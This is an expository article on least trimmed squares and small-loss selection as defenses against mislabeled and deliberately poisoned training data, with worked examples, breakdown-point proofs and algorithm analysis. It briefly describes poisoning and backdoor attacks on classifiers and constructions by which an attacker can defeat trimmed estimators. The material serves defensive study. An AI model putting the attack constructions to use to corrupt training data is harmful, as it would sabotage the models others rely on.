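# Trimmed-loss and small-loss selection against poisoned and mislabeled training data

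## Corrupted training data and the idea of dropping high-loss points

Trimmed-loss training and small-loss selection are ways of fitting a model to data when an unknown part of the data is wrong. Some wrong points may be honest mistakes, such as a blurry picture of a truck that an annotator labeled "automobile". An attacker may have planted others. Either way, the routine is to fit a model, leave out the training points it fits worst, and fit again. Statisticians have studied this in regression since the 1980s as least trimmed squares. Machine-learning researchers later applied it to neural networks trained on carelessly labeled data, and to poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a training set.

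Neither problem is rare. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites reports that between 8.0% and 38.5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong. Evidence of poisoning outside the laboratory is more anecdotal. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft built to learn language from its users, which learned offensive statements from them.

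### Training as minimizing average loss

A supervised model predicts a response y from an input x, and its parameters θ determine the prediction. The loss is a number saying how badly the model fits one training point. In regression it is usually the squared residual, where the residual is the observed response minus the model's prediction. In classification it is usually a quantity that grows as the model gives less probability to the recorded label. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all n points as small as possible:

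L(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

This average weights every point equally, but some points affect the result more than others. The derivative of a squared residual is proportional to the residual, so a point ten times as far from the prediction pulls on the parameters ten times as hard.

The simplest model predicts one constant for every observation, and the constant with the least average squared residual is the mean. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, take five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. Their mean is 6.29. If someone records the fourth value as 63.1, the mean becomes 17.65, far from all five values. The bad value still has by far the largest squared residual under this fit, about 2,066, compared with 127 to 130 for the other four. Dropping it and averaging the rest gives 6.285.

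The more familiar rule for finding outliers, which flags any observation more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, fails on the same numbers. The wrong value inflates the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41, so it lies only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean and the rule doesn't flag it. Statisticians call this masking. Ranking the points by loss still works here because it depends only on the order of the losses, not on the inflated standard deviation.

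The advice to drop high-loss points is as old as the published method of least squares. In *On the Method of Least Squares*, an appendix to his 1805 book on the orbits of comets, Adrien-Marie Legendre told readers to compute the errors that remain after the fit. If some were "too large to be admissible", they should reject the equations that produced them and determine the unknowns from the others. They did not have to start over, because they could subtract the rejected equations' contributions from sums they already had. Legendre gave no rule for how large an error must be to justify rejection, and he did not suggest repeating the step.

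### Kinds of corruption

In the simplest models of mislabeling, the error depends only on the true class. In random, or symmetric, label noise, a label stays correct with probability 1 − ε and changes to each of the other classes with probability ε/(c − 1), where c is the number of classes. In systematic noise, some confusions are more likely than others. Song and colleagues give the example of a "dog" being more likely to be mislabeled as a "cat" than as a "fish". The extreme form is pair noise, where all the errors in a class go to one other class. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) motivates systematic noise with the example of annotators mistaking a truck for an automobile because the image has low resolution.

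Random noise and pair noise are very different problems for a method that ranks points by loss. Suppose there are ten classes and 40% of the labels are wrong. Under random noise, 60% of the pictures of trucks still carry the label "truck" and each other label appears on about 4.4% of them, so the errors form no pattern. Under pair noise, the other 40% all carry the same wrong label, a pattern that a flexible model can learn as easily as any other. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, report the effect of leaving such systematic errors in the training data. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they mislabeled 30% of the automobiles as airplanes and did the same with the other classes. An image classifier's accuracy fell from over 90% to about 70%.

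In practice the chance of an error also depends on the input, since annotators mislabel unclear images more often than clear ones. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes this input-dependent noise as better suited to modeling real annotation errors. Researchers commonly simulate it by computing a separate flipping probability for each image from its features. This noise makes loss-based selection harder, because the wrong labels are concentrated among ambiguous inputs, where correctly labeled points also tend to have high loss.

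All of these corrupt the label and leave the input as it was. The counterpart in regression is response-only corruption. Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015), in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*, write the response of point i as

yᵢ = xᵢᵀw* + bᵢ + noise

where w* is the true parameter vector and bᵢ is zero for every clean point and can take any value for a corrupted one. The noise term is the ordinary small error that affects all the points, clean ones included.

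An attacker who controls both inputs and responses has many more options. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) studies linear regression when the attacker can choose both freely within the range of the training data. Such an attacker can create leverage points, which have extreme inputs and can pull the fit strongly towards themselves. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the inputs but not the labels. The US standards agency NIST (2025) gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus signatures supply the labels.

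Corruption can add bad points to the clean data or replace some of the clean points. Jagielski and colleagues assume addition, where the attacker inserts p points into a dataset of n clean ones, giving a corruption rate of p/(n + p). Because all the clean points are still there, a defense that removed exactly the poisoned points would recover the original dataset. Replacement also destroys information, and an attacker who can choose which points to overwrite will choose the most useful ones.

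### What an attacker wants and what an attacker sees

Researchers classify poisoning attacks by their effect on the trained model. An availability, or indiscriminate, attack aims to make the model worse on everything. NIST describes an early attack on spam filters in which attackers generated spam full of words that occur in legitimate mail. A filter trained on that spam began to block legitimate mail. Ordinary accuracy measurements usually reveal such attacks, and NIST lists trimmed-loss training among the defenses against them.

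A targeted attack changes the model's predictions on only a few chosen inputs, so it is hard to detect from overall accuracy. A backdoor is a planted association between a trigger in the input and an output the attacker chose. In the first published example, which NIST dates to 2017, the attackers added a small patch to some training images and relabeled them as a target class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class.

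Attackers also differ in whether they see the data before choosing the corruption. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) defines an adaptive adversary as one that receives the sample of n points after it has been drawn and may alter up to a share ε of them in any way. An oblivious adversary must choose a corrupted distribution before the sample is drawn, and the learner then draws all n points from that distribution. The corrupted distribution must be within total variation distance ε of the true one, meaning that the probabilities the two assign to any event differ by at most ε.

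In linear regression, algorithms can tolerate far more oblivious corruption than adaptive corruption. Bhatia and colleagues note that earlier methods could recover w* exactly with almost all the responses corrupted, if the corruption was oblivious and the inputs followed a restrictive distribution. No algorithm can guarantee recovery against an adaptive adversary who corrupts half the points. The adversary can pick a rival parameter vector and set each corrupted response to the value that vector predicts. Each model then fits half the data perfectly, and no algorithm can tell which half is genuine. This is consistent with the equivalence in the 2024 paper's title, which holds within a general framework and concerns which problems some algorithm can solve. A particular algorithm may still withstand one adversary and fail against the other.

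Attackers also differ in how much they know about the training procedure. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and even the trained parameters, while a black-box attacker must use substitute data. Cinà and colleagues concede that the white-box assumption is often unrealistic but recommend it for evaluating defenses because it gives the worst case.

### Selecting and refitting

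The procedure itself takes four steps.

1. Fit a model to all the training data.
2. Compute the loss of every training point under the current model.
3. Keep a fixed share of the points, those with the lowest loss, and set the others aside.
4. Fit the model again on the kept points, then return to step 2, until the kept set stops changing or a set number of rounds is over.

Step 2 always covers the whole dataset, so a point that the procedure drops in one round can return in the next. Unlike Legendre's method, the modern methods can therefore correct an early mistake in the selection. The procedure is meant to minimize the trimmed loss, which is the sum of the losses of the kept points, over both the model and the choice of points.

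From here on, the corruption rate ε is the share of the whole training set that is bad, and the trim fraction β is the share that the method discards in each round, keeping 1 − β. The original papers use other letters, and their α is easy to misread because it stands for a different quantity in each of three of the central methods: TRIM, Jagielski and colleagues' defense; ITLM, Shen and Sanghavi's iterative trimmed loss minimization; and TORRENT, Bhatia and colleagues' algorithm.

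| Method | Source | Meaning of α in the source | Conversion | If α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM | Jagielski and colleagues | poisoned points divided by clean points | ε = α/(1 + α) | 16.7% of the data are bad |
| ITLM | Shen and Sanghavi | share of points kept | β = 1 − α | the method discards 80% |
| TORRENT | Bhatia and colleagues | share of points corrupted | ε = α | 20% of the data are bad |

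### Three premises

Selecting by loss makes sense only if bad points have higher loss than clean ones under the current model, the remaining clean points still determine the model, and the user knows roughly how much data to discard.

Shen and Sanghavi offer direct evidence about the losses, having trained networks on four kinds of corrupted data and measured performance on the clean and bad points separately. Two of the datasets were CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, at random in one and systematically in the other. A third mixed images of clothing into a set of handwritten digits, and the fourth contained 250 backdoor images. In all four, the networks did better on the clean points early in training. But it is easy to find data that behave differently. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot the light intensity of 47 stars against their surface temperature. Most of the stars follow a rising line,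 but four giants with extreme temperatures make the least-squares line slope downward. The giants then have residuals no larger than those of some ordinary stars, so ranking by loss under that fit would not single them out. The giants are also correct observations of another kind of star, so a method that did remove them would be removing true data.

The points left after trimming can determine the model only if their inputs vary enough. If they all have the same x, for example, they cannot determine the slope of a line, however clean they are. The theorems of Bhatia and colleagues and of Shen and Sanghavi therefore require every sufficiently large subset of the inputs to be well spread in all directions. Requiring this only of the average subset would not be enough, because an adaptive attacker can corrupt the very points whose removal leaves the rest badly spread. Song and colleagues describe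 a related complaint about older data-cleaning methods, which tended to discard many correctly labeled examples along with the mislabeled ones.

If 100 of 1,000 points are bad, discarding 5% leaves at least 50 bad points in the fit even when the ranking is perfect, and discarding 15% removes at least 50 good ones. The guarantee for TORRENT assumes that β is no smaller than ε, and the one for ITLM under arbitrary corruption assumes that β is strictly larger, so both err on the side of discarding too much. The user therefore doesn't need to know ε exactly, but does need an upper bound on it. For a dataset that nobody has audited, the published range of 8.0% to 38.5% offers little guidance.

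## Least trimmed squares and the breakdown point

The trimmed loss entered regression in 1984. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, pointed out that statisticians who wanted a sturdier version of least squares had always replaced the square with something else, such as the absolute value, and had left the sum alone. He replaced the sum. His main proposal minimizes the median of the squared residuals. A variant in the same article, least trimmed squares (LTS), minimizes the sum of the h smallest:

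θ̂ = argmin over θ of r²₍₁₎(θ) + r²₍₂₎(θ) + … + r²₍ₕ₎(θ)

Here r²₍₁₎ ≤ r²₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ r²₍ₙ₎ are the squared residuals under θ in increasing order, and h = (1 − β)n is the number of points kept. The order, and therefore the set of points kept, depends on θ. Equivalently, one can fit least squares to every set of h points and choose the set with the smallest sum of squared residuals. With 50 points and h = 26 there are about 120 trillion such sets, so in practice programs approximate the minimum.

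Rousseeuw already saw that the error of LTS shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), as in ordinary least squares, while the error of the median version shrinks more slowly, in proportion to n^(−1/3).

### How many bad points break an estimate

The breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted points that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. For an estimator T and a dataset Z of n points, let Z′ be any dataset made by replacing m of the points with arbitrary values. The breakdown point is the smallest m/n for which the distance between T(Z′) and T(Z) has no upper limit over all such Z′. The definition uses no probability distribution and covers every choice of points and replacement values, so it describes an adaptive adversary.

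Least squares has a breakdown point of 1/n. The estimate is a weighted sum of the n responses, so if one response goes to infinity, the estimate does too.

Least absolute deviations minimizes the sum of |rᵢ|. In one dimension it gives the median, which breaks down only when half the data are bad. In regression it also withstands extreme responses, but its breakdown point is again 1/n because a single leverage point can move the fit arbitrarily far. Suppose the model is a line through the origin with slope b, and the attacker places one point at (X, Y). Moving b toward Y/X by a small amount δ reduces the absolute residual at that point by |X|δ and increases the sum of the other absolute residuals by at most δΣ|xᵢ|, where Σ|xᵢ| is taken over the clean points. If |X| exceeds Σ|xᵢ|, the total loss keeps falling until the line passes through the bad point, so the fitted slope is Y/X. The attacker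 can make this slope any value by choosing Y.

Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008), in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, call a leverage point good if it follows the pattern of the majority and bad if it does not. They call a point with an ordinary input and a deviating response a vertical outlier. An attacker who can corrupt only responses cannot move a point to an extreme input, but can still turn a good leverage point into a bad one by changing its response.

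An attacker can break LTS in two ways. One is to control more than n − h points, so that every set of h points contains at least one bad one. The attacker puts all the bad points at an extreme input X with response X². As X grows, a model with moderate parameters has such a large residual there that a steep model passing through the bad points has a lower trimmed loss.

The other way works when the kept set is small. Let d be the number of parameters. The attacker picks a steep model that passes through d − 1 of the clean points and puts h − d + 1 bad points on it. This model fits h points perfectly, so its trimmed loss is zero no matter how steep it is. Rousseeuw used this construction in his proof for the median version.

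The LTS model stays bounded if there are fewer bad points than either attack needs. At least h clean points remain, so the clean model's trimmed loss is at most B, a number that depends only on the clean data. The LTS model's trimmed loss is no larger, so every point it keeps has a squared residual of at most B. At least d of those points are clean, and d clean points determine the model, provided none of them is redundant. The LTS model must pass within √B of these d fixed points, so its coefficients stay bounded.

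The smallest number of bad points that can break LTS is therefore the lesser of n − h + 1 and h − d + 1. The two are about equal when h is (n + d)/2, where the breakdown point reaches its maximum of just under one half. For any trim fraction β below one half, the breakdown point is roughly β. Trimming more than half lowers it to roughly 1 − β. With 50 points and two parameters, for example, an attacker needs 6 points to break LTS at h = 45, 13 at h = 38 and 25 at h = 26, but only 19 at h = 20.

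In a numerical example, Rousseeuw generated 30 good points along y = x + 2 and added a cluster of 20 bad ones around (7, 2), so 40% of the data were bad. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47 and an intercept of 5.62. An estimator that limits the influence of large residuals but not of extreme inputs gave almost the same line. The least median of squares, which also needs 25 bad points to break here, gave a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 2.09. The largest residuals from the least-squares line belonged to good points, so fitting least squares and dropping the worst-fitted points would have removed good data first.

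### Why one half is the limit

The limit exists because an adversary who controls half the data can make those responses fit a different model. Suppose the true parameters are θ, and the adversary chooses a vector v and adds xᵢᵀv to half of the responses. The same dataset, noise included, would have arisen if the true parameters had been θ + v and an adversary had subtracted xᵢᵀv from the other half.

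An estimator returns one answer for this dataset. To stay within a distance b of the truth in both cases, that answer would have to lie within b of both θ and θ + v, which is impossible once v is longer than 2b. The adversary can make v as long as necessary. It only needs to change the responses to do this, so assuming clean inputs does not raise the limit.

In Rousseeuw's version of the proof, the adversary has to corrupt a few fewer points. For any d − 1 points, some direction v satisfies xᵢᵀv = 0 at all of them. Those points fit both models unchanged, so the adversary has to corrupt only about half of the rest. The limit is therefore (⌊(n − d)/2⌋ + 1)/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. Zuo (2022) notes in *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* that LTS attains exactly this value at its best h.

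The proof covers regression equivariant estimators, for which adding xᵢᵀv to each response adds v to the estimate. Some such condition is necessary because an estimator that always returns zero never breaks down.

### Staying bounded and being close

A high breakdown point guarantees only that the estimate stays finite, so the estimate can still be badly wrong. Rousseeuw treated a good breakdown point as necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

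Seven points from Zuo's article show that LTS can keep outliers even when there are too few to break it. Five of the points, (−2, 0.5), (2.5, 2), (3, 2.4), (3.5, 4) and (4, 6), rise together. The other two, (5, −0.5) and (5.5, −0.5), are outliers, and with h = 5 an attacker would need three to break LTS. The least-squares line through the five rising points has a slope of 0.70 and a sum of squared residuals of 6.04. Dropping (−2, 0.5) and (4, 6) and keeping both outliers lowers the sum to 5.97, so LTS selects that set and fits a line with a slope of −1.18.

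Zuo found that a standard program for LTS missed the rising line on these data, and blamed the program's approximations. By this arithmetic, the exact minimizer at the program's default h misses it too.

If the two outliers had responses of −50, any set containing one of them would have a very large sum of squares, and LTS would exclude both. Outliers at a moderate distance do more damage here than distant ones, and an attacker can choose the distance. The maximum bias measures this damage as the largest error that a given share of bad points can cause. Hubert and colleagues describe plotting it against the corruption rate, and the breakdown point is the rate at which this curve goes to infinity.

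Small changes in ordinary points can also cause large changes in the fit, another known weakness that the same seven points illustrate. If the response of the good point (4, 6) is lowered from 6 to 5.9, the sum for the rising set falls to 5.69, below 5.97, and the slope of the LTS line jumps from −1.18 to 0.70. Such jumps happen whenever two very different kept sets have nearly equal trimmed losses. Rousseeuw plotted a related effect for the median version in one dimension, where the influence of a single added observation has sharp peaks that grow higher and thinner as the sample grows.

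### The cost on clean data

Even when nothing is wrong with the data, LTS pays for its protection with a less precise estimate. Efficiency measures this cost as the variance of the least-squares estimate divided by the variance of the LTS estimate, on clean data with normal errors. For large samples, Berenguer-Rico and Nielsen (2025), in *Least Trimmed Squares*, give a formula from which it follows that

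efficiency = (1 − β) − 2cφ(c)

where φ is the standard normal density and c is the cutoff that leaves a share 1 − β of a standard normal distribution between −c and c.

| Trim fraction β (roughly the breakdown point) | Efficiency | Data needed to match least squares |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.1% | 14 times as much |
| 25% | 27.6% | 3.6 times |
| 20% | 35.0% | 2.9 times |
| 10% | 56.1% | 1.8 times |
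| 5% | 72.1% | 1.4 times |

The efficiency in the first row is surprisingly low, since least squares on a randomly chosen half of the data would have an efficiency of 50%. It is lower because the kept set changes with the model. If the model shifts up slightly, points at the upper edge enter the kept set and points at the lower edge leave it. The trimmed loss hardly changes, so minimizing it determines the model's position only loosely.

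The usual remedy is a second fit. Hubert and colleagues estimate the standard deviation of the errors from the kept residuals, correcting for the trimming. They then run ordinary least squares on all points whose residual from the LTS fit is at most 2.24 of these standard deviations. On clean normal data this retains about 97.5% of the points, however many the first fit discarded. The second fit has the same breakdown point as the first and is much more efficient. Gervini and Yohai refine this method by adapting the weights to the data. According to *Robust Linear Regression* (2014), their version keeps a breakdown point of one half and matches least squares asymptotically when the errors are normal.

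This remedy lets people choose the first fit for its robustness alone. *Non-asymptotic analysis of the performance of the penalized least trimmed squares* (2025) mentions several other iterative estimators that often start from LTS for the same reason. But the second fit selects points by their residuals from the first. If the first fit followed the wrong points, as in Zuo's example, the second has no independent way to find the right ones.

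### A model in which LTS is maximum likelihood

To compute standard errors for an LTS estimate, we need a model of how the bad points arise. In the traditional model, the errors are independent draws from a mixture of a normal distribution, with weight 1 − ε, and some other distribution, with weight ε. The variance of LTS then depends on that other distribution, which is unknown. In practice, statisticians use the correction factors for clean normal data, even though they use LTS because the data may not be clean.

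Berenguer-Rico, Johansen and Nielsen (2021), in *A model where the Least Trimmed Squares estimator is maximum likelihood*, start from the estimator and look for a model that justifies it. Gauss did the same in 1809 when he asked which error distribution makes the arithmetic mean the most likely value, and arrived at the normal distribution. In their model, h good errors come from a normal distribution, and the other n − h errors are then drawn from anywhere outside the range of the good ones. Each bad point may have its own distribution, which may depend on the input, so the model allows bad leverage points.

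The maximum-likelihood estimate comes out in three steps.

1. Fix which h points are good. Each remaining point has a distribution of its own, which we can choose freely, and the likelihood is highest if that distribution puts all its mass on the observed value. The bad points then contribute a factor of one, whatever the parameters are.
2. What remains is the ordinary normal likelihood of the good points. Least squares maximizes it, and its maximum is proportional to σ̂^(−h), where σ̂² is the average squared residual of those points.
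3. The likelihood is therefore highest for the set of h points with the smallest σ̂², which is the LTS kept set.

In this model, LTS behaves in large samples like least squares fitted to the good points alone. Berenguer-Rico and colleagues proved this for estimating a mean and a standard deviation, and Berenguer-Rico and Nielsen extended the result to regression. Ordinary standard errors computed on the kept set then need no adjustment for trimming.

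The choice between the two models greatly affects hypothesis tests. Berenguer-Rico and Nielsen simulated tests that should reject a true hypothesis about the slope 5% of the time. They used 100 points, 20 of which were bad leverage points far from the line, and set h to 80. Tests using ordinary standard errors on the kept set rejected 5.0% of the time. Tests using the traditional correction never rejected, because it made the standard errors far too large. Least squares on all the data rejected every time. On 100 clean points, still with h = 80, the traditional correction gave a rejection rate of 3.9%, while ordinary standard errors gave 37.4%. Trimming a fifth of a clean normal sample removes its tails, so the remaining residuals make the errors look much smaller than they are.

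The new theory thus helps only if h is right and the bad points are separate from the good ones. When the simulated leverage points lay just beyond the range of the good data, the rejection rate was 87.7% with 100 points and fell to 6.5% only with 6,400 points. The theory allows a slight overlap between good and bad errors, but an attacker who places points well inside the range of the good errors violates its central assumption.

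Where the assumption holds, LTS can succeed even when more than half the data is bad, because the one-half limit describes the worst case. Berenguer-Rico and colleagues show that LTS can successfully estimate a mean with only slightly more than a third of the data good, if the bad points fall equally on both sides.

### From squared residuals to other losses

The squared residuals in LTS can be replaced with other losses. Shen and Sanghavi use an arbitrary loss, which can be one of those used to train classifiers. The breakdown point is less suited to classification because a class label cannot go to infinity, so another kind of guarantee is needed.

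Shen and Sanghavi give a consistency lemma for θ̂, the exact minimizer of this general trimmed loss. Let F(θ) be the population trimmed loss, which is the expected loss counting only losses up to their (1 − β) quantile under θ. Their identification condition requires the clean model θ* to have a clearly lower F than any model with a different ordinary expected loss: for every a > 0 there must be some b > 0 such that F(θ) exceeds F(θ*) by more than b whenever the expected loss of θ differs from that of θ* by at least a. They also require a bounded parameter space and a smooth distribution of losses. Under these conditions, the average loss of θ̂ over the whole sample approaches that of θ* as the sample grows.

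The lemma concerns average loss, so it does not imply that θ̂ approaches θ*, because two different models can have the same average loss. It also assumes that all the points are drawn independently from one distribution, which rules out an adversary who edits the data after seeing them.

The result depends mostly on the identification condition, which can fail well below the breakdown point. Suppose 60% of the points have responses that are pure noise, so the clean slope is zero, and the other 40% lie almost exactly on y = 2x. Let the inputs and the noise be standard normal, and let β be 50%. The population trimmed loss is then about 0.11 for the clean slope and about 0.007 for a slope of 2. The bad points fit their own line almost perfectly, and the other tenth of the data needed to fill the half that LTS keeps can come from clean points near that line. A slope of 2 is finite, so LTS has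 not broken down, but more data will only bring the estimate closer to the attacker's line.

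## Selecting and refitting in turn: what each round does

Finding the exact minimum of the trimmed loss can take too long to be practical, so most programs run select-and-refit rounds instead.

### Why the exact minimum is out of reach

For a linear model, selection can produce only a tiny fraction of the 120 trillion ways to keep 26 of 50 points. The h points kept are the ones closest to a fitted line, so they all lie in a band around it. *On the Least Trimmed Squares Estimator* (Mount, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2014) shows that a band with d + 1 points on its edges can always pick out the same set, where d is the number of parameters, including an intercept. There are therefore at most 2^(d+1) · C(n, d+1) such sets, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. This bound is 156,800 for a line and 50 points, few enough for a computer to check quickly, but about 3 × 10^49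 for 1,000 points and 20 parameters.

Mount and colleagues give exact algorithms that take time proportional to n² for a line and to n^(d+1) for three or more parameters. They also argue that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. They rely on the widely believed conjecture that deciding whether any d + 1 of n points in d dimensions lie on a common hyperplane takes time proportional to n^d.

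The connection is easiest to see when the model is a plane. Suppose we want to know whether any three points in a two-dimensional set lie on a line. We place the set at x₁ = 1 and its reflection through the origin at x₁ = −1, then pack h − 6 more points tightly around the origin. If three points in the set lie on a line, some plane passes through them, their reflections and the origin, so it fits h points almost perfectly. If no three do, every plane has a much higher trimmed loss, and we can make the ratio between the two losses as large as we like by packing the cluster more tightly. So even a program that only came within a factor of a million of the minimum trimmed loss would solve the geometric problem. Under the conjecture, such a program needs time at least proportional to (n − h)^(d−1) in the worst case.

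The problem becomes easier if we accept a slightly higher average loss on a slightly smaller kept set. Mount and colleagues show that solving LTS exactly on a random sample is then enough, and that the running time grows linearly with n for fixed d and accuracy. But a nearly minimal loss does not guarantee nearly correct parameters. For example, when points are spread evenly through a ball, planes with very different slopes have almost the same trimmed loss.

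Exact computation has improved recently for small linear models. Meng, Gómez and Mazumder (2026), in *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares*, study a version that adds a fixed penalty for each discarded point instead of fixing the number discarded. They report that earlier solvers based on integer optimization could handle about 100 points and 10 features. On synthetic data with 5,000 points and 20 features, their solver took one minute to find a solution and prove it within 1% of the optimum, which no competing method did within an hour.

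### The algorithm

Select-and-refit works with any model that we can train on a subset of the data. In pseudocode, with the training step left open as Update:

```
input: n training points, number of points to keep h,
       starting model θ
repeat
    compute the loss of all n points under θ
    S ← the h points with the lowest loss
    θ ← Update(θ, S)
until the total loss on S stops falling,
      or the round limit is reached
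return θ
```

Two common choices for Update are a full refit and M gradient steps. A full refit finds the parameters that minimize the total loss on S, which in linear regression means one ordinary least-squares fit. Each gradient step draws a small random batch from S and moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that lowers the batch's average loss. Shen and Sanghavi's ITLM allows either choice. In each round, its gradient version can continue from the current parameters or restart from random ones.

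Gradient steps suit neural networks because a full refit would mean training the network again. A small M also means the kept set changes more often, so the model spends less time fitting a poor selection.

The starting model is chosen separately. Shen and Sanghavi suggest fitting it to all the data, which requires no extra information but includes every bad point.

### Why the rounds stop

Write Q(S, θ) for the total loss of the points in S under the model θ. Let θₜ be the model at the start of round t and Sₜ the set that the round selects. A full-refit round then satisfies two inequalities:

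- Q(Sₜ, θₜ₊₁) ≤ Q(Sₜ, θₜ), because θₜ₊₁ is the best model for Sₜ.
- Q(Sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) ≤ Q(Sₜ, θₜ₊₁), because Sₜ₊₁ contains the h points with the lowest loss under θₜ₊₁.

Together, refitting and selecting give Q(Sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) ≤ Q(Sₜ, θₜ). The two sides are the trimmed losses of the new and old models, so a round cannot raise the trimmed loss.

The algorithm stops after finitely many rounds. Let m(S) be the lowest total loss that any model achieves on S. The refit in round t achieves m(Sₜ), and the inequalities imply m(Sₜ₊₁) ≤ m(Sₜ). No set can occur twice while this value strictly falls, and there are only finitely many sets of h points, so the value must eventually stop falling. The algorithm stops when it does. If m(Sₜ₊₁) equals m(Sₜ), then θₜ₊₁ is already a best model for Sₜ₊₁. Provided each kept set has a single best model, another refit would return the same parameters.

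Jagielski and colleagues use the same argument to prove that TRIM terminates. The theorem requires no assumptions about the data, so it holds whatever an attacker has planted.

The result is weaker when the refitting uses gradient steps. A small enough step on the whole kept set still cannot raise the trimmed loss, but a step on a random batch can lower the loss on that batch and raise it on the rest. The parameters may also keep changing slightly after the kept set has settled, so programs that use gradient steps usually stop after a fixed number of rounds.

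The full-refit version reaches a local minimum of the trimmed loss. Unless two points are tied at the cutoff, a very small change in the final model leaves the same h points with the lowest loss, and the model is already the best one for those points. A large change might still lead to a much lower trimmed loss with a different kept set.

### Two bad points, worked by hand

We fit a line through the origin, y = bx, to four clean points, (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), and one bad point. The least-squares slope is Σxy/Σx². We start from the fit to all five points and discard one point per round.

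With the bad point at (5, −5), the first slope is (30 − 25)/(30 + 25) = 0.09. The bad point has a squared residual of 29.8, and the largest among the clean points is 13.2, at (4, 4). The first round therefore discards the bad point and refits to the other four, which gives a slope of 1 and a trimmed loss of zero.

Now let the bad point be (10, 0). The first slope is 30/130 = 0.23, and the line passes closer to the bad point than to (4, 4). The round therefore discards (4, 4), and the new slope is 14/114 = 0.12.

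| Point | Squared residual at slope 0.23 | Squared residual at slope 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| (2, 2) | 2.37 | 3.08 |
| (3, 3) | 5.33 | 6.93 |
| (4, 4) | 9.47 | 12.31 |
| (10, 0) | 5.33 | 1.51 |

The trimmed loss has fallen from 13.61 to 12.28, as the proof requires. But the discarded clean point, (4, 4), still has the largest residual, so the next round selects the same four points and the process stops at a slope of 0.12. The refit has made the wrong selection look better justified, because it lowered the bad point's loss from 5.33 to 1.51 and raised the loss of (4, 4).

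If we start instead from the four clean points, the slope is 1 and the bad point has a squared residual of 100. The process stops at once with a trimmed loss of zero. Both slopes are therefore fixed points of the algorithm on this data. In this example, any starting slope above 2/7 (about 0.29) leads to the right answer, and the slope fitted to all five points is just below that.

The failure can be worse than a slope of 0.12. If we move the bad point to (10, Y), the first round discards (4, 4) for every Y other than 10, and the process stops at a slope of (14 + 10Y)/114. With Y = −1,000 the slope is −87.6. A single bad point can therefore move the slope arbitrarily far, although the exact LTS estimate with h = 4 breaks down only with two bad points. The breakdown point of LTS is a property of the exact minimizer, and an algorithm that starts from ordinary least squares can share its sensitivity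 to a single bad point.

An attacker who controls only responses could make the point (10, 0) from a genuine observation at (10, 10). This point is dangerous because it contributes 100 of the 130 units in Σx², so the first fit depends mostly on its response. If the bad point were at x = 5 instead, the first round would discard it whatever its response. Theorems about when the rounds recover the clean model rule out such fixed points by assuming limits on both the corruption rate and the influence of any small group of inputs.

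### FAST-LTS: many starts, few rounds

Since the result depends on the start, the obvious remedy is to try many. FAST-LTS, the most popular program for LTS, starts from very small random subsets, because a small subset has a better chance than a large one of containing no bad points. Mount, Netanyahu and colleagues (2016) describe the procedure in *A practical approximation algorithm for the LTS estimator*:

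1. Draw d points at random and fit the model that passes exactly through them.
2. Run a small fixed number of select-and-refit rounds, usually two.
3. Repeat this for many random draws and save the few results with the lowest trimmed loss.
4. Continue the rounds from each saved result until they stop, and return the model with the lowest trimmed loss.

In the example with (10, 0), d is 1, so each draw is a single point. Any of the four clean points gives a slope of 1, so one draw succeeds with probability 4/5 and three draws all fail with probability 1/125. The program can choose between the results by comparing their trimmed losses, which are 0 at the good fixed point and 12.28 at the bad one.

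Each round must compute all n losses, which is slow on a large dataset. FAST-LTS therefore does most of its computation on nested subsamples. Salibian-Barrera and Yohai (2006) adapt the idea to another estimator in *A Fast Algorithm for S-Regression Estimates*. They draw 2,000 points, divide them into four groups of 500, and try the random starts within each group. They then improve the best candidates on all 2,000 points and run only the best of those on the whole dataset.

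The chance of drawing d clean points is about (1 − ε)^d, so the number of draws needed for at least one clean subset with probability 1 − δ is

N ≥ log δ / log(1 − (1 − ε)^d)

Salibian-Barrera and Yohai calculate that when 20% of the data is bad, a 99% chance (δ = 0.01) of drawing at least one clean subset requires 398 random draws for 20 parameters, over 322,000 for 50 and more than 22 billion for 100.

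Even these numbers are optimistic, because a clean subset can give a poor model. If its inputs lie close together, a little noise in the responses changes the slope a lot. Mount and colleagues prove a bound that accounts for this. With probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of 4(2/q)^d ln(1/δ) random fits, where q = h/n, has a trimmed loss within a certain factor of the minimum. The factor depends on how well spread the inputs of the optimal kept set are. For q = 0.8, 20 parameters and δ = 0.01, the bound requires about 1.7 billion fits. Fewer may be enough, and the bound ignores the improvement from the rounds, which they say seems significantly harder to analyze.

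Salibian-Barrera and Yohai used simulations to measure how much the rounds help. They generated samples of 400 points from a regression model with 36 parameters, all truly zero. In each sample, they placed 10% of the points at a single extreme input, with a response on a line with a nonzero slope. They counted how often the LTS program ended near the outliers' slope, adjusting the number of starts so that all versions of the program took about the same computing time.

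| Slope of the outliers | No rounds, 5,200 starts | One round, 1,400 starts | Two rounds, 900 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 91% | 64% | 86% |
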